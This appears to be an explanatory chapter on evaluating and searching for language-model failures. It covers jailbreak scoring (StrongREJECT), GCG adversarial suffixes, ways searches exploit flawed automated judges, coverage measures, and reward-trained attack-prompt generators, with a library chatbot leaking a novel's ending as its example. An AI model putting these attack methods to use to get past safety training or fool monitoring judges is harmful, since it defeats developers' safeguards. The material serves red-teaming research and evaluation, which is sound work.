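The chatbot might also reply, "Sure, here is the name of the murderer: it is the person who committed the murder." This is empty compliance, a reply that opens affirmatively but contains nothing the developers wanted to withhold. A search that scores only the opening can score an empty answer as highly as a useful one. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, saw replies that were repetitive, unrelated to the request, or outlines with no content.

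The usual repair is to judge the whole reply. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a widely used scoring method for this purpose. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

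where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives the chatbot's empty answer the lowest rating for being specific and the middle rating for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0 and 0.5, so the score is 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues, who used the same formula with a different language model as judge, counted only scores above 0.5 as successes.

Souly and colleagues developed the method after trying to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% for an attack that translated requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. Most of the replies were empty or incoherent. They then had people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple check for refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of replies by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for their own method. The phrase check also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Its ranking correlated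 at −0.39 with the ranking based on people's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

This is partly because the attacks that got past a model's refusal training also tended to make the model less capable. A prompt can therefore remove the refusal but also make the answer worse.

Judging whole replies is slower than computing the loss on a short opening, because the model has to write a reply to each candidate prompt. This is a reason to use the loss during the search and apply the judge only to the best candidates. However, the search may then spend most of its time on prompts that the judge will reject.

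### How many successes survive a stricter judge

Two papers report GCG's success rate as measured by both a check for refusal phrases and a stricter judge. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the stricter judge, and Nguyen and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with the StrongREJECT instructions.

| Source | Target model | No refusal phrase | Stricter judge | Share surviving, at most |
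|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 67% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 58% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 34% | 18% | 53% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 90% | 34% | 38% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 74% | 28% | 38% |

The last column divides the stricter rate by the looser one. It gives an upper limit because the stricter judge may accept some replies that the phrase check rejects, such as an apology followed by a full answer. This happened in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, where a persuasion attack on Vicuna succeeded on 92% of requests according to the phrase check and 100% according to the Qwen3 judge.

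At least a third to three fifths of GCG's apparent successes therefore failed the stricter standard. These are small models, and Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their judge against human labels, so the exact shares may be wrong. On a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, Tan and colleagues could not use the phrase check because the model rarely wrote the expected refusal phrases in its reasoning. GPT-4o classified 4.0% of the attacks on that model as successful.

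Human labels show a similar gap for other attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared several judges on two existing datasets. One dataset excludes refusals and contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, none of them GCG. People had labelled only 73 of these replies (22%) as successful, so the other 257 were neither refusals nor successes.

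### Fooling the judge

A stricter judge helps only if the search can't exploit its mistakes. Suppose the judge flags any reply that puts a character's name next to the word "murderer". The search might find a prompt that makes the chatbot write "gardener murderer butler murderer vicar murderer". This reply would get a high score even though it accuses everyone and so reveals nothing.

Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for inoffensive prompts with toxic outputs. They tried using neural toxicity classifiers in the objective, but the search returned text that fooled the classifier without being what they were looking for. They switched to a much simpler score, which rates each token separately and ignores its context:

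φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − p(xᵢ)) + Σ log p(oᵢ)

Here p(v) is the probability that token v is toxic by itself, according to a toxicity classifier. The first sum runs over the tokens of the prompt and rewards inoffensive ones, while the second runs over the output and rewards toxic ones. Because the score ignores context, the search can't raise it with odd combinations of harmless words. But the score also misses insults made of harmless words, and it counts an offensive word in a dictionary entry as abuse. A similar score for the library would miss "The gardener did it", because no single word in that sentence reveals anything by itself.

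A search can exploit a judge's errors even when its objective doesn't include the judge. A method that samples many replies and keeps any that the judge flags will also keep the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand acceptable replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% among 1,000 acceptable replies and above 99.99% among 10,000.

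Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 to each of 50 unaltered requests, and the success rate depended heavily on the judge. Every request had at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so a check for those phrases would count all 50 as successes. The Qwen3 judge found a success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check found one for about 42%. Repeated sampling did expose real failures, but the phrase check would count more than twice as many as the manual check found.

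*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines both ways of exploiting a judge. Its five attacks include a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the search, and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. People rated 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, which would mean that 78% were false alarms, but it prints the percentages the other way round, so the split is uncertain. It also finds that Best-of-N benefits especially from false alarms.

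The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. They may do better on ordinary replies, because every reply in the sample had already passed one judge. Still, the result suggests that a second judge is a weak safeguard against the first one's mistakes.

Mu's results are more encouraging, probably because nobody had selected the replies for convincing a judge. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful replies in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark gives a single overall verdict and did worse. In the dataset without refusals, about 35% of the replies it flagged were actually unsuccessful.

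A judge's accuracy also depends on the language model that runs it. *JailMeter* (2026) argues that the wording of an attack can distort StrongREJECT scores, and proposes extracting the relevant parts of a reply before judging them. It reports 97.3% accuracy on its own dataset. When Mu ran the same procedure with a different language model, the procedure was less accurate than JADES, which was 95.2% accurate. StrongREJECT reached 93.0% in that test, so any distortion there was limited.

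Having people read the final results is a better check than adding another automated judge, but it is slow and expensive. It is practical for a few dozen prompts but not for every candidate in a search.

### Prompts that no ordinary user would send

Token-swap searches often return gibberish because the loss measures what the model does after a prompt, not how likely anyone is to write that prompt. A string of unrelated word fragments and punctuation might make the library's chatbot name the murderer, although no visitor would type such a string.

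To get more natural prompts, Jones and colleagues added a fluency term to ARCA's objective. For a prompt of m tokens, it is

φ_fluency(x) = [log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)] / (m − 1)

Fluency is the average log-probability that the language model gives to each token of the prompt after the first. If the last three tokens of a readable four-token prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, its fluency is −1.54. A gibberish prompt whose last three tokens have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.002 has a fluency of −7.44.

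The search multiplies the fluency term by a weight and adds it to the rest of the objective. With a weight of 0.5, the readable prompt has an advantage of 0.5 × 5.91 = 2.95. If the log-probability of the output has a weight of 1, the gibberish prompt scores higher only if it makes the output more than about 19 times as probable as the readable prompt does (e^2.95 ≈ 19).

Choosing the weight is difficult. If it is too low, the search still returns gibberish, and if it is too high, the search returns fluent prompts that don't cause the failure. Jones and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 when looking for specific outputs. The term can also reward repetition, because repeated text is easy for language models to predict. And a fluent prompt may still be rare, because the term measures how well the words fit together, not how often users send the prompt.

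The researchers also fixed the first few tokens of some prompts, using openings such as "She said" or the name of a celebrity. This guarantees that the prompt begins naturally and concerns a chosen subject. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, fixing two tokens of a six-token prompt also cuts the number of possible prompts by a factor of 2.5 billion. But the search can find only failures that follow the fixed opening, so the tester has to guess which openings lead to failures.

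The prompts that the search finds may become more natural as models improve. Even without the fluency term, the prompts that ARCA found for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, were easier for GPT-3 to predict than those it found for the smaller GPT-2.

### Hard cases

A tester can learn very little from an unreadable prompt about how often the library's visitors will see spoilers by accident. But someone who wants a spoiler could copy the prompt from a website and paste it into the chat, so for a tester worried about deliberate misuse, the prompt is evidence of a real failure.

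An unreadable prompt is more informative if it also works on models that weren't used in the search. Some of GCG's nonsense suffixes did, so they probably exploit something that several models share rather than a quirk of one model's weights. But this doesn't show that the same weakness would affect ordinary users.

The wording of the output can also help show whether a found prompt is trivial. When Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 some prompts they had found on GPT-2, GPT-3 completed them with similar insults in different words. Both models had probably learned the same offensive association, which is a more useful finding than a string that triggers one exact phrase.

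A request to repeat offensive words is harder to classify because it depends on what the developers want. A translation service has to reproduce offensive words to translate accurately, while the developers of a tutor for young children may not want it to produce them at all. In the library, a visitor who has finished the novel might ask the chatbot to correct the spelling of "The gardner did it". The reply would contain the ending but wouldn't spoil it for that visitor.

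Researchers also differ on whether a reply that only repeats the prompt counts as a success. The exact-string test by Zou and colleagues counted a match even if the string appeared in the prompt, which suits a tester who wants to know whether users can dictate a model's exact words. JailbreakRadar, one of the judges in Mu's comparison, requires a reply to add something substantial beyond repeating the prompt, so it is better for testing whether users can get anything new out of the model.

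### A test for any found prompt

Whether a prompt is trivial therefore depends on the question the tester is asking. The following steps can be applied to any prompt that a search returns:

1. Decide what the prompt is supposed to show, such as whether a failure can happen or how often it happens, and for which users.
2. Compare the reply with the prompt. If the reply only repeats what the prompt supplied, check whether the developers object to the repetition itself.
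3. Compare the reply with the original request. It should answer that request and contain something the developers wanted to withhold.
4. Ask a person who took no part in the search to judge the whole reply, and record how many prompts and replies the search tried.
5. Consider who could send the prompt and who would be likely to.

Suppose a search returns a string of gibberish that gets the chatbot to name the murderer. The name doesn't appear in the prompt, and a librarian who has read the novel confirms that it is correct. This one prompt is enough to show that a determined visitor can get a spoiler. But the prompt is trivial if the tester wants to know how often visitors see spoilers by accident, and it would be better to look at the chatbot's replies to ordinary messages.

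## What coverage means and why one prompt gives little of it

A prompt can pass all of these checks and still cause only one failure. How much a tester can learn from it depends on its coverage, the share of the model's failures that it represents.

Suppose the library's chatbot gives away an ending once in 10,000 uses, or about 1,000 times in ten million. A librarian collects 1,000 of these failures and sorts them into four kinds.

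| Kind | What happens | Share of failures | Number in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A visitor asks for a plot summary, and it includes the ending | 60% | 600 |
| Sequel | A visitor asks about a sequel, and the reply reveals how the first book ends | 25% | 250 |
| Translation | A visitor writes in another language, and the chatbot is less careful | 10% | 100 |
| Role-play | A visitor asks the chatbot to speak as the detective, who names the murderer | 5% | 50 |

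Coverage by probability is the sum of the shares of the kinds a search has found. Coverage by number is the number of kinds found divided by the total. The two measures can rank searches in opposite orders. A search that finds only summary failures covers 60% by probability but 25% by number. A search that finds the other three kinds covers 40% by probability and 75% by number.

The gap can be much larger in practice. *STADS* (2018) borrows both measures from ecology, treating each test of a computer program as a caught animal and each behaviour of the program as a species. Its main example tests a widely used image library with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds randomly altered inputs to software. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path through the program was 7 in a million. Coverage by probability was therefore above 99.999%, but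 the fuzzer had found only about 78% of the paths it could reach. After another 12 hours, it had found about 98%. The example shows that the two measures can differ greatly when many kinds are rare, although it concerns paths through a program rather than failures, and the fuzzer ran for a week without causing a crash.

A developer who wants fewer spoilers in ordinary use should care most about coverage by probability. Coverage by number matters more when people deliberately look for rare weaknesses.

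### The failure posterior

Coverage by probability needs a distribution to measure against. The natural one is the failure posterior, the distribution of a model's inputs and outputs, given that a failure has occurred. For a prompt x and an output y that together count as a failure, it is

p(x, y | failure) = p(x) × P(y | x) / P(failure)

and it is zero for every other pair. Here p(x) is the probability that someone sends the prompt, P(y | x) is the probability that the model replies with y, and P(failure) is the overall failure rate. Picking one of the chatbot's failures at random, with every failure equally likely, is the same as drawing from this distribution.

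The formula depends on both how often people send a prompt and how often it fails. Suppose 60,000 of the ten million uses ask for a plot summary and 1% of them fail, while only 100 ask for role-play but half of those fail. That makes 600 summary failures and 50 role-play failures, so summary failures are 12 times as common even though a role-play request is 50 times as likely to produce a spoiler.

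The idea predates language-model testing. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the equivalent formula for the distribution of disturbances that make systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars fail. They point out that this distribution can't simply be computed, because its formula includes the failure rate, which the tester is usually trying to estimate.

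### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A set of found failures can differ from the failure posterior by leaving out some kinds of failure or by including too many failures of a rare kind. The two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, correspond to these errors. Let p(k) be the share of the model's failures that belong to kind k, and q(k) the share of the search's results that belong to it.

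forward KL = Σ p(k) × ln(p(k) / q(k))

reverse KL = Σ q(k) × ln(q(k) / p(k))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when each kind of failure has the same share in the search's results as in the model's failures. Forward KL averages over the model's failures, so it penalizes a search for missing kinds that occur, while reverse KL averages over the search's results, so it penalizes a search for returning kinds that are rare among the model's failures.

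If a search returns only summary failures, its reverse KL is 1 × ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The kinds of failure it missed have q(k) = 0, so they add nothing. The forward KL is infinite because its term for sequel failures is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0).

| What the search returns | Coverage by probability | Coverage by number | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only summary failures | 60% | 25% | 0.51 | infinite |
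| Only role-play failures | 5% | 25% | 3.00 | infinite |
| Every kind except summary, in proportion | 40% | 75% | 0.92 | infinite |
| All four kinds, equally often | 100% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| All four kinds, in proportion | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By reverse KL, finding only summary failures is almost as good as finding all four kinds equally often. Someone who looked only at that number could easily overlook 40% of the failures.

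Forward KL penalizes the omission too heavily, because missing a kind that makes up 0.001% of failures would also give an infinite score. If the search returned summary failures 97% of the time and each other kind 1% of the time, its forward KL would fall from infinity to 0.83. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that sample from such posteriors, therefore limits how much any one missed response can add to the score.

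Methods trained to reduce one direction of KL divergence may do worse on the other. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) compared ways of sampling toxic stories from a small story-writing model. A reinforcement learning method that minimizes reverse KL had the best reverse score, 0.98, but a forward score of 1.32. Their own method, which minimizes a forward KL, scored 1.11 and 1.07. In their other two tasks, one method was best in both directions, so the training objective is only part of the explanation.

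### The argument against relying on one prompt

The argument has three premises:

1. A found prompt proves that a failure exists.
2. The search selects prompts for low loss, and neither frequency nor variety affects the choice.
3. A model's failures have several causes.

If all three are true, one found prompt says little about the rest of the model's failures.

#### A found prompt proves that a failure exists

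Few people dispute this, provided that the judge was right, the prompt is not a trivial solution and the tester has kept the output.

Corso and colleagues define a safety property as a statement that a certain bad event will not occur, so one example of the event proves the statement false. A single spoiler therefore disproves "The chatbot never names the murderer," but it is compatible with "The chatbot names the murderer less than once in 10,000 uses," which is a claim about a rate.

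#### The search selects for low loss

Token-swap search uses the loss −log P(y | x). Unlike the failure posterior, this loss leaves out p(x), the probability that anyone sends the prompt. It also scores only one output, the target string.

Suppose the target string is "The gardener did it". A role-play prompt produces exactly these words 40% of the time, for a loss of 0.92. Summaries reveal the ending in many different wordings, so a request for a summary produces these exact words only once in 10,000 tries, for a loss of 9.21. The search will rank the role-play prompt far above the summary request, although summaries cause 12 times as many spoilers.

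Adding p(x) to the objective directs the search toward the most likely failure, which Corso and colleagues treat as a separate task from finding any failure. The result is still a single point, and it may not belong to the most common kind of failure. If role-play failures make up 5% of all failures, and half of them consist of one popular prompt and one fixed reply, that pair makes up 2.5% of all failures. Summary failures could make up 60% in total without any single pair reaching 0.1%, so the most likely failure would be a role-play failure.

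*RADIUM* (2024), which tests robots in simulation, also criticizes searching only for the most severe or most likely failure. It instead samples from a distribution that balances severity against likelihood. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding individual failures tend to converge on one and leave the rest unexplored.

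A similar problem affects language models that researchers train to write attacks. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the reward. Once the attacking model finds a few prompts that work, training makes those prompts more probable, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to look for others. This convergence on one or a few successful patterns is called mode collapse. *Active Attacks* (2025) finds that even methods designed to improve coverage can concentrate on failures that are easy to find.

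A search might reach a kind of failure more often if a huge number of prompts trigger it, so common kinds of failure may plausibly be easier to find. But a failure that many prompts trigger isn't necessarily common in ordinary use, because few people may send those prompts. Billions of gibberish prompts could trigger the same failure without making users encounter it any more often.

#### Failures have several causes

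This premise has the least direct evidence. If every failure came from the same weakness, any found prompt would represent all of them, no matter how the search selected it.

The closest measurements come from simulated control problems, where researchers can sample enough failures to estimate their full distribution. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) compares its sampling method with two earlier ones, the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing. The earlier methods had coverage scores below 0.5 on a toy problem, a balancing pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, which were the only systems tested where the researchers identified separate groups of failures. This suggests that having several kinds of failure is common enough to matter even in simple systems, but not universal.

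For language models, the evidence is less direct. Translation, persuasion and optimized suffixes all get past refusal training, and their success rates vary differently from model to model. Several suffixes together also worked on more requests than the best one alone. Both findings suggest more than one cause, but neither shows how many there are or what share of failures each explains. Attacks that look very different could still share a cause, such as refusal behavior that breaks down whenever a prompt looks unusual.

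The premise is therefore likely but unproven, and it may hold for some models and not others. A tester who has found one prompt can't tell whether the premise holds for their model without looking for more prompts.

### How much one prompt can represent

The four kinds show how much coverage depends on how a failure is selected. Suppose a tester draws one failure at random from the posterior and can recognize its whole kind from that one example. The tester will draw a summary failure 60% of the time and cover 60% of failures, a sequel failure 25% of the time and cover 25%, and so on. The expected coverage is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², or 43.5%, compared with 5% for a search that always ends at role-play.

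If the search finds a role-play prompt and developers fix all failures of that kind, 950 of the 1,000 failures expected in ten million uses would remain. If it finds a summary prompt instead and they fix all failures of that kind, 400 would remain. Blocking only the exact prompt found would prevent almost none of the failures.

Both figures assume that the repair doesn't affect the other kinds of failure. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) alternates between predicting failures of an engineering design and changing the design, and it warns that the predictions are probably out of date after each change. Training the chatbot to avoid role-play spoilers might also make it more careful with summaries, or it might create a new kind of failure. The tester would have to sample again to find out.

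A single found prompt also gives the tester no way to estimate what is missing. *STADS* uses the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

In the image library, 447 paths had appeared once in 63.6 million inputs, which gives the 7 in a million above. If a tester samples 20 of the chatbot's failures and gets twelve summaries, five sequels, two translations and one role-play, only one kind has appeared once, so the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. With a single failure, the estimate is 1/1, or 100%. That figure is far too rough to take literally. It is so high because the tester has no evidence that the kinds are running out until one of them turns up twice.

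The estimator also assumes that the chance of observing each kind stays about the same throughout the test. Token-swap search badly violates this assumption because every step starts from the best prompt so far. Applying the formula to the thousands of prompts tried in one search would mostly measure how similar those prompts are.

### Restarting from random points

Running the search many times from random starting prompts and keeping all the results can improve coverage, but it does not produce a random sample of failures. Each run moves toward lower loss, so many different starting points may lead to the same kind of prompt.

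Suppose a run ends with a role-play prompt 90% of the time, a summary prompt 7%, a sequel prompt 2% and a translation prompt 1%. Ten runs have a 35% chance of producing only role-play prompts. A tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one translation prompt. If the target string is an English sentence that the chatbot never writes when it replies in another language, no number of runs will find a translation prompt.

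The proportions will also be misleading. After 1,000 runs, the tester will probably have found all four kinds, but about 900 of the results will involve role-play, which causes only 5% of failures. From these counts, role-play would seem to be the main problem.

Restarts do work in some settings. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) searches for failures with a sampler that moves step by step through possible disturbances and spends more time on the more probable ones. In a simple example with two groups of failures, a single run may stay in one group and never reach the other, so the method starts several runs from different places. According to the paper, the number of runs has to grow with the number of groups and the size of the search space. The space of prompts is very large and the number of failure groups is unknown, so a tester can't know in advance how many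 restarts are enough.

Restarts are most useful when the runs differ in more than their starting point. Changing the target string, the language or the part of the prompt that the search can edit gives each run a different objective, so a different kind of failure can become the easiest to find.

### The case for one counterexample

People who think one counterexample is enough can accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't matter, because of what developers claim and what attackers need.

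If developers say that their model will not help with a crime, one prompt that gets it to help shows that they are wrong. It also shows that their training did not prevent the failure and, if they didn't know about it, that their testing missed it. On this view, the important discovery is that the developers did not know what their model would do, and a second or tenth prompt adds little.

One prompt can also do a lot of damage. GCG's universal suffix got Llama 2 to comply with most of the new harmful requests that researchers tried. An attacker needs only one such prompt, and can then use it thousands of times or publish it.

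After their attack succeeded, Zou and colleagues suggested that developers should consider replacing the whole approach of repairing models that can already produce harmful content. They compared the situation with the history of image classifiers, where the best defences against small malicious changes are slow, reduce accuracy and usually work only against narrowly defined attacks. Their method worked on hundreds of requests and several models, which is considerably stronger evidence than one prompt. The reasoning is similar in both cases, because a weakness that is easy to find may be a sign that the approach itself is flawed.

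### Existence, frequency and variety

The counterexample view is right that one failing prompt proves a model can fail, and for some failures that is enough to act on. If even one set of working instructions for a weapon would be unacceptable, developers who learn that their model can produce one have enough reason to withhold or restrict the model, however rarely it does so.

But checking only whether a counterexample exists does not distinguish models that fail rarely from models that fail often. In the 2023 tests, GCG's suffixes worked on at least some requests to all five commercial models, ranging from very few for Claude 2 to most for GPT-3.5.

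Attackers matter partly because they can make a rare failure common by spreading the prompt that causes it. Suppose someone posts the role-play prompt on a popular forum, and role-play requests rise from 100 to 10,000 in ten million uses. If half of them still fail, they cause 5,000 spoilers, more than five times as many as the other three kinds together. To predict this, a tester who has found the prompt also needs to know how reliably it works and how many people are likely to use it.

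This variety weakens the counterexample view. An attacker needs only one prompt, so a developer who wants to stop attackers has to deal with every kind of failure. If the developer repairs only role-play, someone who wants a spoiler still has three other ways to get it. A developer can learn from one counterexample that there is work to do, but not how much there is or when it is finished.

The argument about what developers knew still holds despite this reply. An unexpected failure is evidence that their testing has gaps, even if it doesn't show how large the gaps are. The evidence is stronger when the failure was easier to find. A failing prompt that turns up in the first ten ordinary questions is much more damaging to the developers' claims than one that takes a week of optimization with access to the model's weights.

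### Coverage depends on the grouping

If testers group failures by topic, a universal suffix covers many kinds. If they group them by cause, it may cover only one.

The same problem affects the library's figures. Suppose the librarian splits the summary failures by genre into twelve kinds, each making up 5% of all failures. There are now fifteen kinds in total. Finding a summary failure for a detective novel now covers 5% by probability instead of 60%, and 7% by number instead of 25%. If the librarian instead puts every spoiler into one group, any found prompt has 100% coverage by both measures.

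Coverage by probability still depends on whether the tester groups similar failures. A single prompt and reply might make up one in 10,000 of the chatbot's failures, so finding it covers 0.01% unless the tester also counts similar pairs as covered. KL divergence depends on the grouping too. For a search that returns only this pair, reverse KL is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, when the four kinds are the units, but ln(10,000), or 9.21, when each pair counts separately.

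Software testers can often use a tool to group inputs. In *STADS*, a program records which path each input takes or where it causes a crash, and the tester chooses the grouping that suits the objective. Language models have no equivalent record of why they failed. Testers can group failures by subject, style of attack or the harm they cause, but two prompts on the same subject may make a model fail for different reasons.

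Grouping failures by repair would be closer to what developers need. Two failures would be the same kind if one change to the model prevented both. But developers can't tell which failures a change prevents until they make it, and a broad repair groups more failures together than a narrow one. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) instead maps how harmful a model's behaviour is across a continuous space of prompts, so that failures form regions rather than separate kinds. This removes the need for sharp boundaries, but the size and shape of the regions still depend on how the map arranges the prompts.

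### Coverage depends on who sends the prompts

The failure posterior includes p(x), so it changes when users send different prompts, even if the model stays the same. Before the forum post, a search that finds only role-play failures covers 5% of failures by probability. Afterwards, role-play accounts for 5,000 of 5,950 failures, so the same search covers 84%.

Developers of a deployed model can estimate p(x) from past conversations, although these are little help with attacks that nobody has tried yet. Before release, they have to guess or borrow data from another product. Engineers who have no usable probabilities can instead measure how evenly their tests fill the space of possible inputs, as Corso and colleagues describe. For an aircraft, that space might consist of wind speeds and positions, and covering it evenly makes sense. But most possible prompts are gibberish, so tests spread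 evenly across them would include few of the prompts that people write.

A testing tool also has its own input distribution. *STADS* stresses that its estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a search can change only a twenty-token suffix after an English request, even perfect coverage of the prompts it can reach gives no information about long conversations or requests in other languages.

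## Methods that look for many different failures

A token-swap search returns one prompt per run, so a tester who wants many kinds of failure has to run it many times and hope the runs find different ones. The alternative is to train a language model to write the test prompts. This prompt generator can write thousands of prompts with little compute, but it improves coverage only if those prompts cause different failures.

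### A question generator that settled on one word

In 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They used the model behind the chatbot to write the questions and a smaller model to judge whether the replies were offensive.

At first they didn't train the generator. They gave it the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 failures.

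They then used these results to generate harder questions. One method put five earlier questions into the generator's prompt as examples, picking each with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an r of 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with an r of 0.5. This raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Fine-tuning the generator on the questions that had caused failures produced questions that caused failures about as often but were less varied.

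Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. The generator writes a question, is rewarded according to how offensive the judge scores the reply, and becomes more likely to write questions like those that earned high rewards. At the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions got an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

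At that rate, 1,000 questions would produce over 400 failures, compared with about 37 from the untrained generator. But the 400 might be nearly identical, while the 37 could include several kinds of failure. Choosing a generator by attack success rate alone could therefore give worse coverage.

A more cautious setting produced questions about as difficult and varied as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from any generator, so some of the generated questions probably exposed failures that people trying to be provocative would miss.

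### Why maximizing reward narrows the search

Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to maximize the expected reward

J = Σ π(x) × R(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the generator writes prompt x, and R(x) is the average reward for that prompt. This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the largest R(x). The generator reaches the maximum by writing only the best prompt. If two prompts are equally good, writing both earns no more than writing one, so the objective gives no reason to keep the second.

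The training process makes this worse because the generator learns only from the prompts it writes. Once it stops writing questions in other languages, for example, it gets no more evidence about whether they work, so mode collapse can happen even when many other prompts would succeed.

Perez and colleagues tried to limit the collapse with a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the generator to move away from the model it started as. A common form of the objective is

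J = Σ π(x) × R(x) − β × Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the reverse KL divergence between the trained generator and the starting model. The generator that maximizes this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β)

Suppose a generator searches for questions that make the library's chatbot produce spoilers. Summary questions produce a spoiler 1% of the time, sequel questions 5%, translation questions 10% and role-play questions 50%. The reward is the probability of a spoiler. The table shows what the best generator would write for different values of β.

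| Generator | Summary | Sequel | Translation | Role-play | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| β = 0.2 | 29.7% | 21.8% | 14.0% | 34.5% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 43% |
| β = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A weaker penalty gives more failures but less variety. Even with β at 0.2, where the questions look well mixed, role-play accounts for 86% of the failures. Some kinds of prompt succeed much more often than others, so a varied set of prompts can still produce mostly one kind of failure.

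The penalty also can't help with prompts that the starting model almost never writes. If only one in a million of its questions is in Welsh, and those questions fail as often as the other translation questions, a β of 0.1 leaves them at less than one in a million. Hong and colleagues also object that a strong penalty forces the generator to imitate a model that may be bad at finding failures, and that a generator can stay random while repeating prompts it has already tried, since the penalty doesn't reward finding new ones.

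### Rewarding prompts that are new

In curiosity-driven red teaming, Hong and colleagues therefore pay the generator for novelty. For each prompt x and reply y, the total reward is

R(y) − β × (KL penalty) − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)

The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the generator was unlikely to write. B₁ is higher when the prompt shares fewer word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ is higher when its meaning is less similar to theirs. The λ values weight each part. The method compares a new prompt with every prompt generated since training began, so the bonus for an idea shrinks as the generator repeats it.

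In a simplified version for the library, the reward might be the probability of a spoiler minus 0.6 times the prompt's average similarity to earlier prompts. After many role-play questions, another one has a spoiler probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9, so its reward is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.04. A translation question has a spoiler probability of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.1, so its reward is 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04. The generator now gets a higher reward by switching to translation questions, although they succeed only a fifth as often.

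Hong and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2. The generator had to add a few words to the beginning of a film review so that GPT-2 would continue it with something toxic. Curiosity-driven training succeeded about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning and found more varied prompts. Against Dolly 7B, a model trained to follow instructions, it succeeded more often and again found more varied prompts. Exploring can raise the success rate as well as the variety, because the first pattern that works may not be the best one.

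*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler diversity term. Its reward is the judge's confidence that the output is harmful plus a measure of how far apart the prompts in the current batch are. With prompts from two separately trained generators, an average of 31% of GPT-2 XL's outputs were toxic, compared with fewer than 1% of the sentences it wrote without a prompt.

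Without the diversity term, the generator wrote prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. A generator that maximized expected reward would at least have found a prompt that worked, but training can get stuck on a useless pattern before it finds a useful one. A diversity term may therefore help the generator find any failures at all.

If the diversity reward compares prompts only within a batch, a generator could write the same 100 varied prompts in every batch and collect the full reward each time. Hong and colleagues found that a similar diversity reward produced less variety than curiosity rewards. However, they describe their version as rewarding varied replies from the target model, while Casper and colleagues measured the variety of the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

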